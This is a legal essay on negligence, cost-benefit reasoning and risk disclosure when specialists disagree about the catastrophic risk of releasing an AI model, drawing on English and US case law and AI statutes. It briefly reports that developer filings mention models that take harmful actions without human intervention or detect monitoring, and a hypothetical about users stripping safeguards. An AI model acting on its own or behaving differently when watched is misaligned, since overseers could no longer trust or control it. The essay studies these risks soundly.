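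In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), the House of Lords considered how the gravity of a possible injury bears on negligence. Edward Paris, a council garage hand who was practically blind in one eye, was hammering at a bolt when a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. The council had not given him goggles, which mechanics doing this work did not usually wear. The Court of Appeal had held that his bad eye was irrelevant because it did not make an accident more likely. All five Lords rejected that reasoning, but only three held the council negligent. The other two thought the chance of an accident too small to require goggles even for him.

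*The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, an Australian appeal that the Privy Council decided in 1966, concerned a small risk that would have cost nothing to avoid. A ship's engineers carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, near a wharf where welders were repairing other ships. The oil caught fire two days later. Furnace oil is very hard to light on water, and the trial judge thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid held that a reasonable person would not neglect even a small risk without a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of avoiding it. The ship's charterer had no such reason, since spilling oil was unlawful and wasted money.

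Under that ruling, the majority's figure of one in 10,000 would be enough to require the developer to fix any fault it could fix for free. Expensive precautions are harder to judge. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case under a mining safety statute, Lord Justice Asquith excused the mine owner only if the cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk. Gilles thinks the ordinary English law of negligence applies a relaxed version of this test, requiring people to take a precaution unless its burden plainly outweighs the risk. An English developer might therefore have to spend somewhat more on testing than it is worth, which would matter if the cost and the benefit were close.

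### Learned Hand's formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted her ropes. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Her owner sued. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the opinion about tugs and radios, had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended.

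Hand said that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability multiplied by the injury:

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He considered the short winter days, the crowded wartime harbour and the attendant's need to go ashore sometimes, and decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

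English judges rely even less on arithmetic. According to Gilles, they call a risk "quite small" or a cost "very significant" and then decide, without evidence from either side of what the competing interests are worth. In *Henderson v Carron*, a Scottish case of 1889, flames from a furnace burned two steelworkers in separate accidents, killing one. The company could have made the furnace safe only by putting it out and cleaning it, which it said cost £700, far more than the £150 in damages for both men. The court still held the company liable because the danger was considerable.

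There is also no fixed probability above which a person must act. Law Gazette reports that in a House of Lords case about children and an abandoned boat, Lord Hoffmann said that the duty to act also depends on whether avoiding the risk would involve undue cost or giving up an otherwise reasonable activity. A judge in London would therefore probably not do the calculations below, but they show which assumptions decide the case. A judge who weighs the matter in words has to make the same assumptions without noticing them.

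### The release example in figures

If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use when they assess safety rules, ten thousand deaths are a loss of $100 billion. The 90 days of testing would remove only a quarter of the risk, so the $100 million cost should be compared with a quarter of the expected loss.

On the majority's figure, the expected loss is 0.01% of $100 billion, or $10 million. The testing is worth a quarter of that, $2.5 million, but would cost $100 million, forty times as much. On the minority's figure, the expected loss is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. The testing is then worth $500 million, and a company that skipped it to save $100 million would look reckless.

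A court could split the difference by weighting each estimate by the share of specialists who hold it:

0.7 × 0.01% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.607%

The expected loss is then $607 million and the testing is worth about $152 million, so the developer should have run it.

Forecasters often combine probabilities another way, by averaging the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the majority they are 0.0001 ÷ 0.9999, whose natural logarithm is −9.210. For the minority they are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, whose logarithm is −3.892. The average, with the same weights, is:

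0.7 × (−9.210) + 0.3 × (−3.892) = −7.615

Converting this back gives odds of about 0.000493, or a 0.049% chance. The expected loss is about $49 million and the testing is worth about $12 million, so the developer was right to skip it.

| Estimate used | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Value of the testing | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's | 0.01% | $10 million | $2.5 million | No |
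| Minority's | 2% | $2 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Weighted average | 0.607% | $607 million | $152 million | Yes |
| Average of log odds | 0.049% | $49 million | $12 million | No |

The testing pays for itself if the chance of disaster is at least 0.4%, or one in 250. Under the weighted average, the combined estimate reaches that level when the minority's weight (w) satisfies this equation:

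w × 2% + (1 − w) × 0.01% = 0.4%

The verdict changes once the minority gets 19.6% of the weight. Averaging log odds instead raises that threshold to about 69%, a majority of the weight.

### Which average a court should use

The two averages suit different situations. If either the majority or the minority is right, and the minority has a 30% chance of being right, the laws of probability require the weighted average. Averaging the log odds makes more sense if every specialist is making a rough guess at the same quantity, some guessing ten times too high and others ten times too low. Statisticians also like this method because it gives the same result whether one averages the specialists' opinions before or after they all learn a new fact and update on it correctly.

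In the release example, the weighted average seems the better choice if the groups differ mainly over whether users can remove the model's safeguards. Users either can or can't do this, and a figure halfway between the two estimates fits neither case. But the weight should then be the chance that the minority is right, which the survey does not measure. A view held by 30% of specialists could have a 5% or an 80% chance of being true.

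Each method can also go badly wrong. If only four specialists in a thousand were certain of disaster and everyone else said one in 10,000, the weighted average would still justify the testing. It would value the testing at $152 million, with less than $2 million of that coming from the majority's estimates. The average of log odds is too sensitive to very low estimates. If the majority had said one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, the value of the testing would fall from $12 million to about $4,000, although nobody can know that a new model is that safe. A court that allowed either calculation would first have to check whether the extreme opinions deserved any weight.

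In a civil court, the families must prove on the balance of probabilities that the developer was careless. They do not have to prove that the higher estimate is probably right, because a careful person deciding in advance does not treat a 30% chance of being badly mistaken as zero. Paris's employer, for example, could be careless without thinking that Paris would probably lose his eye. The developer would therefore misapply the standard if it tried to avoid averaging by asking the court to accept the estimate that is more likely to be right, one in 10,000, and disregard the other.

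A company that openly chose the logarithmic method before it knew the result would be hard to call negligent for that choice alone, and its reasoning would probably have the logical basis that *Bolitho* requires. Its position would be much weaker if its files showed that it had tried both methods and kept the answer that would cost it less.

### Doubt about the estimates

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that very low estimates of risk are seldom as low as they look. An argument that a disaster is unlikely gives the right probability only if the argument is sound. The full probability has to include the chance that it isn't:

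P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

When an argument makes disaster look extremely unlikely, the risk from a flaw in the argument can be much larger than the risk if the argument is sound. "Probing the Improbable" uses the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider as its main example. It also cites the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which was far more powerful than its designers expected because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion.

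Suppose the majority admits a 5% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and that the risk would then be 2%. Its estimate rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, which makes the testing worth $27 million on the majority's own view, eleven times as much as before. The same kind of doubt changes a high estimate by a much smaller factor. If the minority's reasoning had a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be only 0.01%, its estimate would fall by about half and the testing would still be worth $251 million.

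It is hard to know what chance of harm to assume if an argument for safety fails. The 2% in this calculation comes from the minority, so a majority that doubts the minority's competence need not accept it. The conclusion may also be true even if the argument for it is flawed. Physicists, for example, replaced their first reason for thinking colliders safe with a better one. Still, a developer that relies on a figure of one in 10,000 should be able to explain how it allowed for its own mistakes.

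Experts may also share a mistake. If the whole 30% took their figure from one experiment, a court should ask how likely that experiment is to be right about the new model. If the answer is 10%, the combined risk is about 0.21% and the testing is worth $52 million, which is not enough. Five hundred more specialists citing the same experiment would not change that. The court should check the majority's numbers in the same way, because seventy specialists who all assume that the safeguards will hold will all be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

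### Delay, rivals and loss that nobody can undo

If the $100 million is only the developer's own cost, the comparison leaves out losses to people who would have used the model during the 90 days. Under the weighted average, the testing is worth $52 million more than it costs. At $10 million a life, that advantage disappears if the delay results in more than five deaths that the model would have prevented.

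English judges take such benefits into account. In a 1946 case, Asquith pointed out that limiting every train to five miles an hour would prevent accidents but slow national life intolerably. Denning said in *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954) that saving life or limb justifies risks that the pursuit of profit does not. A developer could use this reasoning if hospitals were waiting for its model. The reasoning would be less persuasive if a delay mainly meant that subscribers used the previous version for three more months.

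The testing saves nobody if a rival's model causes the same disaster. If that would happen in half the cases the testing would prevent, the testing is worth only $76 million under the weighted average. It stops being worth its cost once rivals would cause about a third of those disasters anyway.

However, each of the three companies could make this argument about the other two, and if courts accepted it from all of them, nobody would test. English judges can avoid this problem because, Gilles finds, they tend to ask whether everyone in the defendant's position should take a precaution. When a window cleaner sued his employer in *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1952), the Lords treated the claim as a test case for the trade and considered what it would mean to fix safety hooks to vast numbers of buildings. If each of the three AI models carries its own equal risk, testing all of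 them would cost $300 million and be worth about $455 million. A court that looked at the whole industry would have little reason to excuse one company because the others were also careless.

The formula also counts 10,000 deaths as 10,000 separate losses of $10 million. Many people would think it worse for one disaster to kill a whole town than for accidents to kill the same number of strangers across a continent, and the law allows for that view to some extent. *Paris* is the closest authority, because losing a second eye is much more than twice as bad as losing the first. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a catastrophe after which nobody could rebuild or learn from the mistake.

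Irreversibility also affects the timing of the decision. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but it can still release the model after waiting 90 days. Keeping that choice open has value beyond the risk that the tests remove. The advantage is smaller for a model that the developer can withdraw, though someone may do harm before the developer withdraws it.

### Tiny chances of vast loss

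If courts took expected losses seriously, a critic could seemingly stop any project by describing a large enough disaster. At $10 million a life, the death of all 8 billion people is a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it would justify spending $80 million to remove the risk. Nobody can show that a new medicine, or a new kind of search engine, carries a smaller risk than that. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises his victim an astronomically large reward for handing over his wallet.

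In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, Lord Reid said that a person may ignore a mere possibility that would never influence a reasonable mind. This test excludes critics who offer only a frightening story, much as the German constitutional court dismissed the complaint about black holes. But it sets no numerical threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying in the next day and does not worry about it. In the release example, the majority's figure is exactly Buffon's threshold.

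Another problem with a fixed cutoff is that small risks add up. A company might reasonably ignore a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster from releasing one model. But if the industry released a hundred such models, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%. Nobody should ignore a risk that large, yet a cutoff for each release would let every developer ignore its share.

It also helps to count the tiny chances on both sides. A delayed model might have helped to stop a pandemic, and anyone allowed to invent a one-in-a-billion disaster from releasing a model can as easily invent one from delaying it. Such speculation cancels out or gives no guidance. Evidence does give guidance, as when an experiment in which beginners used a model to plan an attack makes the story about release much more likely than the one about delay. The plaintiff must also show that the precaution would reduce the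 danger, and a critic who can't describe how the disaster would happen will struggle to show that 90 days of tests would make it less likely.

The minority's warning in the release example still stands. A one-in-50 chance is not tiny, and people routinely insure their homes against smaller ones. The objection is stronger against warnings of human extinction, where the loss is so large that giving the worried side almost any weight decides the result. In those cases the formula can't be used to tell good warnings from bad ones, and a court would have to rely on the quality of the evidence.

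### Inquiring, testing and stopping

Finding out which side is right can be worthwhile even when the full testing is not. Suppose the minority has only a 5% chance of being right. The weighted average value of the testing is then about $27 million, and the developer may skip it. But suppose a two-week experiment would settle the dispute. If the minority proved right, the developer would run the tests and gain $400 million in reduced risk after paying for them. A 5% chance of that gain is worth $20 million, far more than two weeks of a few researchers' time would cost. This supports the duty to investigate suggested by the cases about employers and manufacturers, and it shows why a small minority can justify an inquiry even when it doesn't justify any other step.

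Cancelling the release would remove all of the model's risk, so it is worth four times as much as the testing: $10 million on the majority's figure, $607 million on the weighted average and $2 billion on the minority's. The court would have to weigh this against everything that the developer and its users would have gained from the model over its whole life. If those gains exceeded $2 billion, as they easily might for a leading model, even a judge who fully accepted the minority's estimate could not justify cancellation by this calculation, though the same judge should find the failure to test plainly negligent.

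English courts have been wary of requiring people to stop a risky activity. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a storm flooded a factory and left an oily film on the floor. The company spread all the sawdust it had, but this did not cover the whole floor, and a worker slipped and crushed his ankle. The trial judge found the company negligent, but the Court of Appeal did not. The House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal, because the danger was not serious enough to require the company to close a works that employed 4,000 people.

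The window cleaner in *Christmas* had more success, but on narrow grounds. He fell 27 feet when a sash closed on his fingers. In the Court of Appeal, Denning said that employers who could not afford proper safeguards should not ask men to do such work at all. The Lords also found the employer negligent, but only for failing to tell its men to test the sashes and failing to give them wedges to keep the windows open. They did not need to decide whether window cleaning was too dangerous, because a wedge would have prevented the accident.

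Those cases don't settle what a court would do if the danger were much worse and no cheaper precaution worked. If the minority in the release example feared a million deaths instead of 10,000, cancelling the release would be worth $200 billion by the minority's estimate, about $60 billion by the weighted average, and nearly $5 billion even by the average of log odds. The case for cancelling therefore depends heavily on how many people the model might kill, as well as on how many experts are worried. With 10,000 feared deaths, the families would do much better to argue that the developer should have spent the 90 days.

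## What must be disclosed when experts disagree

A developer that decides against the 90 days of testing could still tell people that 30% of specialists consider its model dangerous. In medicine, British courts no longer let the profession decide which risks must be disclosed, so a doctor cannot defend silence by calling colleagues as witnesses that they would also have said nothing. If the same rule applied to AI developers, the support of the other 70% would not excuse a developer for withholding the minority's warning.

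### *Montgomery* and material risk

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. Diabetic mothers faced a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick behind the mother's pelvis after the head has emerged. Doctors can usually free the baby, though the emergency may injure the mother. The chance of nerve damage in the baby's arm was about one in 500, and the chance of brain damage or death was lower.

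Montgomery told her consultant, Dr Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention the risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. She thought a grave injury was very unlikely, and believed that if doctors raised the subject "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she considered bad for mothers. The baby's shoulders got stuck for 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm, both of which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

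The Scottish courts dismissed the claim because a responsible body of doctors would also have said nothing. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) reversed that decision. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed accepted that doctors need professional skill to identify the risks of a treatment. But they held that a patient's right to hear about those risks is a matter for the courts, since patients may have reasons for their choices that have nothing to do with medicine. If *Bolam* governed disclosure, it would protect differences in how much doctors respect their patients as if they were differences between schools of medical thought. (A court today would therefore treat John Bolam's complaint that nobody had warned him under a different rule from his other two.)

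A doctor must now take reasonable care to make sure the patient knows of any material risks in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The court refused to reduce materiality to a percentage because whether a risk is material also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and what alternatives are available.

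McLellan therefore had to tell Montgomery about both the 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia and the smaller risk of lasting injury, and discuss a caesarean with her. McLellan could then have explained why she preferred a vaginal delivery. Doctors must explain risks in terms the patient can understand, and the judges warned them against "bombarding" patients with technical detail or relying on a signed form. A doctor may withhold a risk if disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health, but not because the patient might make a choice the doctor dislikes.

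In *Ten years on*, Mulheron (2026) reviews about 100 later cases. A risk of one in 100,000 was too small to be material, single-digit percentage risks often were material, and judges disagreed about risks of around one in 1,000. The novelty of a treatment also counts. In *Mills v Oxford University Hospitals*, a patient with a brain tumour won partly because his surgeon had used a keyhole technique that was still developing. If the people threatened by the model in the release example were patients, the minority's risk estimate of 2% would almost certainly be material, while the majority's estimate of 0.01% might not be.

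But *Montgomery* leaves unclear which figure a doctor should give when colleagues disagree. As Mulheron explains, estimating the size of a risk is still professional judgement, so *Bolam* and *Bolitho* apply to it. A doctor who could defend the lower estimate might be entitled to give only that estimate.

But doctors can't rely entirely on their own experience. The surgeon in *Chester v Afshar* had performed about 300 similar operations a year for more than 20 years without seeing the nerve injury his patient suffered, but the risk was still material. In *Ollosson v Lee*, a doctor's knowledge that colleagues had seen chronic pain after vasectomies helped make that risk material. Those colleagues had seen injuries, whereas most of the AI minority are making predictions. The five-person team's experiment comes closest to the evidence in *Ollosson*.

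### *McCulloch* and the alternatives a doctor rejects

Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into a Scottish hospital with chest pains in March 2012. Scans showed fluid around his heart, and one possible cause was pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, reviewed a later scan and visited him on 3 April. He looked much better and said he had no pain. She thought the diagnosis was uncertain and did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He went home three days later and died the next day after a cardiac arrest.

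McCulloch's family argued that Labinjoh should have told him about the drugs and let him choose. Their expert would usually have prescribed them even without pain, to reduce the inflammation and the fluid. The health board's expert saw no clear benefit for a patient without pain, and cited McCulloch's stomach trouble as a reason not to prescribe them. The trial judge found neither opinion illogical.

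In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the family and held that the *Bolam* test determines which alternative treatments are reasonable, and therefore which ones a doctor must mention. The judges imagined a condition with ten possible treatments, each supported by a responsible body of opinion. If a doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body agrees, the doctor must describe those four and their material risks. The doctor may leave out the other six, even if he or she knows that a responsible body of colleagues considers one of them reasonable.

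The judges did not want the law to make doctors offer treatments they thought wrong for the patient. They also feared that doctors would list every conceivable option in case a court later disagreed with them, and that patients would understand less as a result. Ruck Keene points out in *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent* that the English Court of Appeal had reached the same conclusion a few weeks earlier.

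*McCulloch* has divided legal scholars. *Disappointingly clinical* argues that it contradicts *Montgomery* and could undo much of the progress *Montgomery* made. Hobson, in *Still No(,) More Bolam Please*, finds it too deferential to doctors. Tan, in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, considers the decision defensible but criticises the judges for ignoring Singapore's highest court, which had read *Montgomery* as applying the patient's point of view to alternatives as well as risks. Mulheron defends the decision, arguing that recognising a useless or harmful treatment takes clinical skill. She adds that *Bolam* has never required a professional to anticipate the opposing school's view, and cites *Adams*, the case about the council's windows.

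Mulheron's defence is persuasive for treatments that a doctor thinks useless or dangerous. It is less persuasive when two schools disagree about whether a cheap and fairly safe drug is worth trying, because the value of a small chance of benefit is partly for the patient to judge, and a patient who never hears of the other school cannot ask it for a second opinion.

The bereaved families might argue that the developer should have told the public about the 90 days of testing as an alternative. By analogy with *McCulloch*, a developer that considered the tests pointless, with support from the 70%, would not have to mention them. It would still have to disclose the material risks of the release it chose. Dissenters who want disclosure should therefore focus more on the danger they have found than on the precaution they prefer.

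### Advisers who may be wrong

Lawyers sometimes have to warn clients that the legal advice they are giving might be wrong. In 1998 Iain Barker was planning to sell a business group worth £30–40 million, in which he was the main shareholder. Paul Baxendale-Walker, a solicitor who specialised in tax avoidance, recommended that he first give his shares to an offshore trust for the company's employees. After Barker's death, his family would be able to benefit from the trust, free of capital gains tax and inheritance tax. Baxendale-Walker's firm charged about £2.4 million.

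The tax exemption did not apply if a trust allowed the shareholder or his close relatives to benefit "at any time". Baxendale-Walker read the law as allowing Barker's family to benefit after he died. In 2010 the tax authority disagreed. Barker paid about £11.3 million to settle, then sued his advisers.

Barker did not claim that the firm's reading of the law was negligent, since a competent tax solicitor could have held it. The trial judge thought this reading was probably right and noted that several experienced specialists had looked at the scheme over the years without raising the objection. He held that the firm did not have to warn Barker about the objection.

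In *Barker v Baxendale Walker Solicitors* (2017), the Court of Appeal overturned that decision. Lady Justice Asplin held that the firm should have warned Barker of a significant risk that the scheme would fail for this reason. An adviser can be right about the law, or at least not negligent, and still have a duty to explain that a court may disagree. The duty depends on how strong the opposing argument is, how likely a dispute is, and how much the client could lose. It can arise even when the arguments are not finely balanced. Barker's scheme was aggressive, the tax authority was likely to challenge it, and the possible tax bill was very large.

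Asplin gave no weight to the specialists who had missed the problem. They had examined the scheme for different purposes, one had relied on another's expertise, and the most eminent had later accepted that the opposing argument was strong. Lord Justice Patten added that the firm had never carefully assessed the rival readings. A court taking the same approach to AI would ask how many of the 70% had studied the minority's argument.

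An adviser may have to warn a client about an opposing view even when that view is wrong. In *Barker*, the judges thought that the opposing view, held by the tax authority, was probably right. But in *Balogun v Boyes Sutton and Perry*, decided earlier the same year, the Court of Appeal agreed with a solicitor that his client's lease allowed the client to use a ventilation shaft he needed for his restaurant. It still held the solicitor negligent. The wording left a real risk that another court would decide otherwise, so he should have warned his client and tried to get the wording changed.

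A general warning may not be enough. The trial judge in *Barker* found that the firm should at least have told its client, Barker, that the tax authority might challenge the scheme and win. But that "general health warning" would not have stopped Barker from using the scheme, while a warning about the specific flaw would have.

These cases are the dissenters' best authority on disclosure because they separate holding a view from keeping quiet about the case against it. The support of the 70% might make it reasonable for a developer to reject the minority's estimate, but not to conceal it. However, an opposing legal opinion is itself a danger to the client, because a tax inspector or judge may hold it and impose it on them. By contrast, a specialist's belief that a model could help someone make a pathogen does not make the model more capable. In science, an opposing opinion matters only as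 evidence that the adviser may be wrong, so the duty to disclose it should depend on how good that evidence is.

### Bystanders who cannot choose

If warned, Montgomery could have asked for a caesarean and Barker could have turned down the scheme, but most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill could do nothing with a warning. This affects causation as well as fairness. Montgomery won partly because McLellan's own evidence suggested that a properly informed patient would have chosen a caesarean. Families bereaved by an AI catastrophe would have to prove that a warning would have led somebody to take action that would have saved their relatives.

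A few recipients could act on a disclosure. Hospitals could stock up on a treatment, power companies could fix weaknesses in their software, and a government could ask the developer to wait. Requiring a developer to tell these recipients what it knows therefore makes more sense than requiring a general announcement.

Doctors and solicitors also take responsibility for particular people, while a developer usually has no relationship with the people its model may harm. American courts have sometimes required professionals to warn third parties. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court refused to extend this duty to a whole neighbourhood. A county had released a young offender who had threatened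 to kill an unnamed local child, and he killed one within a day. The court thought that a general warning would have done little to protect anyone, and a developer could argue the same about warning the whole world.

The analogy is stronger in other respects. Montgomery depended on McLellan for information, and outsiders depend even more on a developer because they cannot examine an unreleased model. The Supreme Court's distinction between medical expertise and patients' rights also applies, because technical expertise cannot settle how much danger strangers should bear.

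The absence of consent therefore weakens the legal case for a duty to warn the public, because the medical duty to warn exists to let patients choose. But it does not justify taking less care. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling stranger, even after explaining the risks. English law treats dangerous premises similarly. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, a warning protects the occupier from a visitor's claim only if it was enough to make the visitor reasonably safe. By that standard, a candid report on a model's dangers would be no defence to claims by people who could not avoid them, and the developer would still need to take reasonable precautions.

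Disclosure can also increase the danger, since the minority's best evidence may include instructions for removing safeguards. *Montgomery*'s exception for harmful disclosures suggests that the developer could give the details to a government body and tell the public only that the weakness exists. But the developer should not conceal the weakness to avoid demands for a delay, just as McLellan was not entitled to stay silent because her patients might choose caesareans.

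### What the statutes require

Legislatures can require a developer to disclose risks whether or not it has a relationship with the people at risk. California did so in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk more broadly than most experts who fear extinction would. Its definition includes certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When the companies release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of these risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may leave out details that would endanger public safety.

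SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break that rule if it published the estimate of one in 10,000 as its staff's view when most of its risk team believed the risk was one in 50. But the statute excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and it does not expressly require a company to mention that outside experts disagree.

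Employees who work on safety risks come closest to having a right to an answer. SB 53 requires large developers to let them report a substantial danger anonymously inside the company, and to send the person who reported it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. But those updates might never explain why the company thought the warning was mistaken, and outside researchers have no right to receive them.

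New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California does. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor may discover a warning that a company ignored, but checking whether a company followed its own framework is different from judging whether it accepted too much risk.

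The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who follow its safety chapter must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider each model's risks acceptable, what would undermine that reasoning, and whether outsiders' views informed their decision. They must also provide any available reports from independent evaluators, so a critical evaluator's findings should reach the regulator. The code treats employees' freedom to challenge decisions about risk as a sign of a healthy company.

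None of the four appears to contain a general duty to report or answer dissenting assessments. Legislators could fill much of this gap by requiring companies to include the strongest known objection to the release, and their reply to it, in the documents they already produce. Companies would choose the objection themselves and might pick a weak one, but dissenters could then publicly point out what was missing.

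California nearly enacted a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of mass casualties and comparable harm. A court would have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the danger and how its safety plan compared with other companies' plans, but neither factor would have been decisive. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. SB 53 does not include the duty of reasonable care, so a Californian plaintiff still has to rely on the duty in ordinary negligence law.

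### What Anthropic told its investors

American securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose the facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, a test much like the one in *Montgomery*. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That part has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

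Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay quotes its warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The company also acknowledged that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), an earlier draft of the filing covered the difficulty of testing models that behave unexpectedly or detect monitoring. The draft also emphasised the need to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

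In a lawsuit, these passages and the company leaders' public warnings would be better evidence of foreseeability than of breach. Companies describe risks broadly in such filings partly to protect themselves from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned, so the passages don't show that Anthropic considers a catastrophe likely. They resemble the general health warning in *Barker* more than a warning about a specific flaw. Anyone can read the filing, and an investor who finds the risk too high can decline to buy the shares, but the people the technology might kill have no similar way to opt out.

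### What the developer should tell people

Suppose the developer in the release example publishes a report stating only that experts consider a disaster extremely unlikely. The developer has read the five researchers' experiment and has reasons for rejecting it, but mentions neither. *Barker* would probably require the developer to disclose the experiment if it were advising a client. Its legal duty to the strangers who later die is much less clear.

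An honest report would be only a few sentences longer. The developer could give both groups' estimates and say that the groups disagree mainly about whether users can remove the safeguards. It could describe its own test of the safeguards, explain what the test could not detect, and send the sensitive details to the government a month before the release. All of this would take almost no effort compared with the longer tests.

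Health officials who received the details might use the month to prepare, or might persuade the developer to wait. If they did neither and 10,000 people died, the developer's honesty would not be a defense against the families' claim that it should have run the tests. The families could use its report to prove that it knew about the minority's warning.

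## Proof, prevention before harm, and liability without fault

Even if the families use the developer's report to prove breach, they still have to prove that the missing precaution would have saved their relatives, and that the criminal who misused the model is not solely responsible under the law. The developer must also have enough money to pay them. Nobody could sue after the worst disasters the dissenters fear, because nobody would survive them.

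### Whether the tests would have prevented the disaster

English and American courts both begin with the "but for" test, which makes a defendant liable only for harm that would not have happened without its breach. In the release example, the 90 days of testing would have removed a quarter of the risk. If 10,000 people die and nobody learns how it happened, there is a 25% chance that the tests would have prevented the disaster. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so the families would fail to prove causation even though they had proved breach.

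The families would have a stronger case if they knew how the safeguards had failed. If the attacker removed them by the method that the five researchers had described, and the tests would have covered that method, the chance might be 90%. A specific warning therefore helps the families prove causation as well as breach. If they argue only that the developer should have investigated, then under *Bolitho* the developer could not escape liability by saying that it would have released the model whatever it found, if that release would also have been negligent.

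Judges have occasionally relaxed the test for causation. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a man worked in dusty brick kilns and cycled home unwashed because his employer provided no showers. He developed dermatitis. Doctors could say only that showers would have reduced the risk, but the House of Lords held the employer liable. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), it refused to relax the test for a premature baby who went blind after doctors gave him too much oxygen, because the oxygen was only one of several possible causes. The families' case would resemble *McGhee* if this model had clearly helped the attacker, and *Wilsher* if a rival's model or a textbook might have helped instead.

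The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects these ordinary rules to work for AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce accepts that an opaque system may make it hard to show what would otherwise have happened, but considers this difficulty familiar from other fields. Burges Salmon notes that the Taskforce cites the exception in *Fairchild* (2002), which allows some workers with asbestos cancers to sue any employer that materially increased their risk.

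The final statement also discusses "material contribution". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this principle applies when several wrongdoers contribute to one injury and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. If an attacker had combined help from three carelessly released models, the principle might make all three developers liable, but it would not make a developer liable if the attacker never used its model.

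American courts may be more generous to claimants. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman died of a lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take double the maximum dose of a drug. The court reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back to search for a missing sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay in full, although a search might well have failed to find him.

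However, judges are usually lenient about causation when the breach is clear, as the captain's was. A developer that 70% of specialists support has less clearly breached its duty, so the families would be least likely to benefit from this leniency when experts disagree.

### When someone else misuses the model

The taskforce's comparison with knife makers also concerns causation. According to Freshfields, a criminal's independent decision to stab someone usually breaks the chain of causation between the knife maker and the injury. The more general-purpose a system is, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the panel's exceptions for obviously dangerous systems and preventable misuse to apply.

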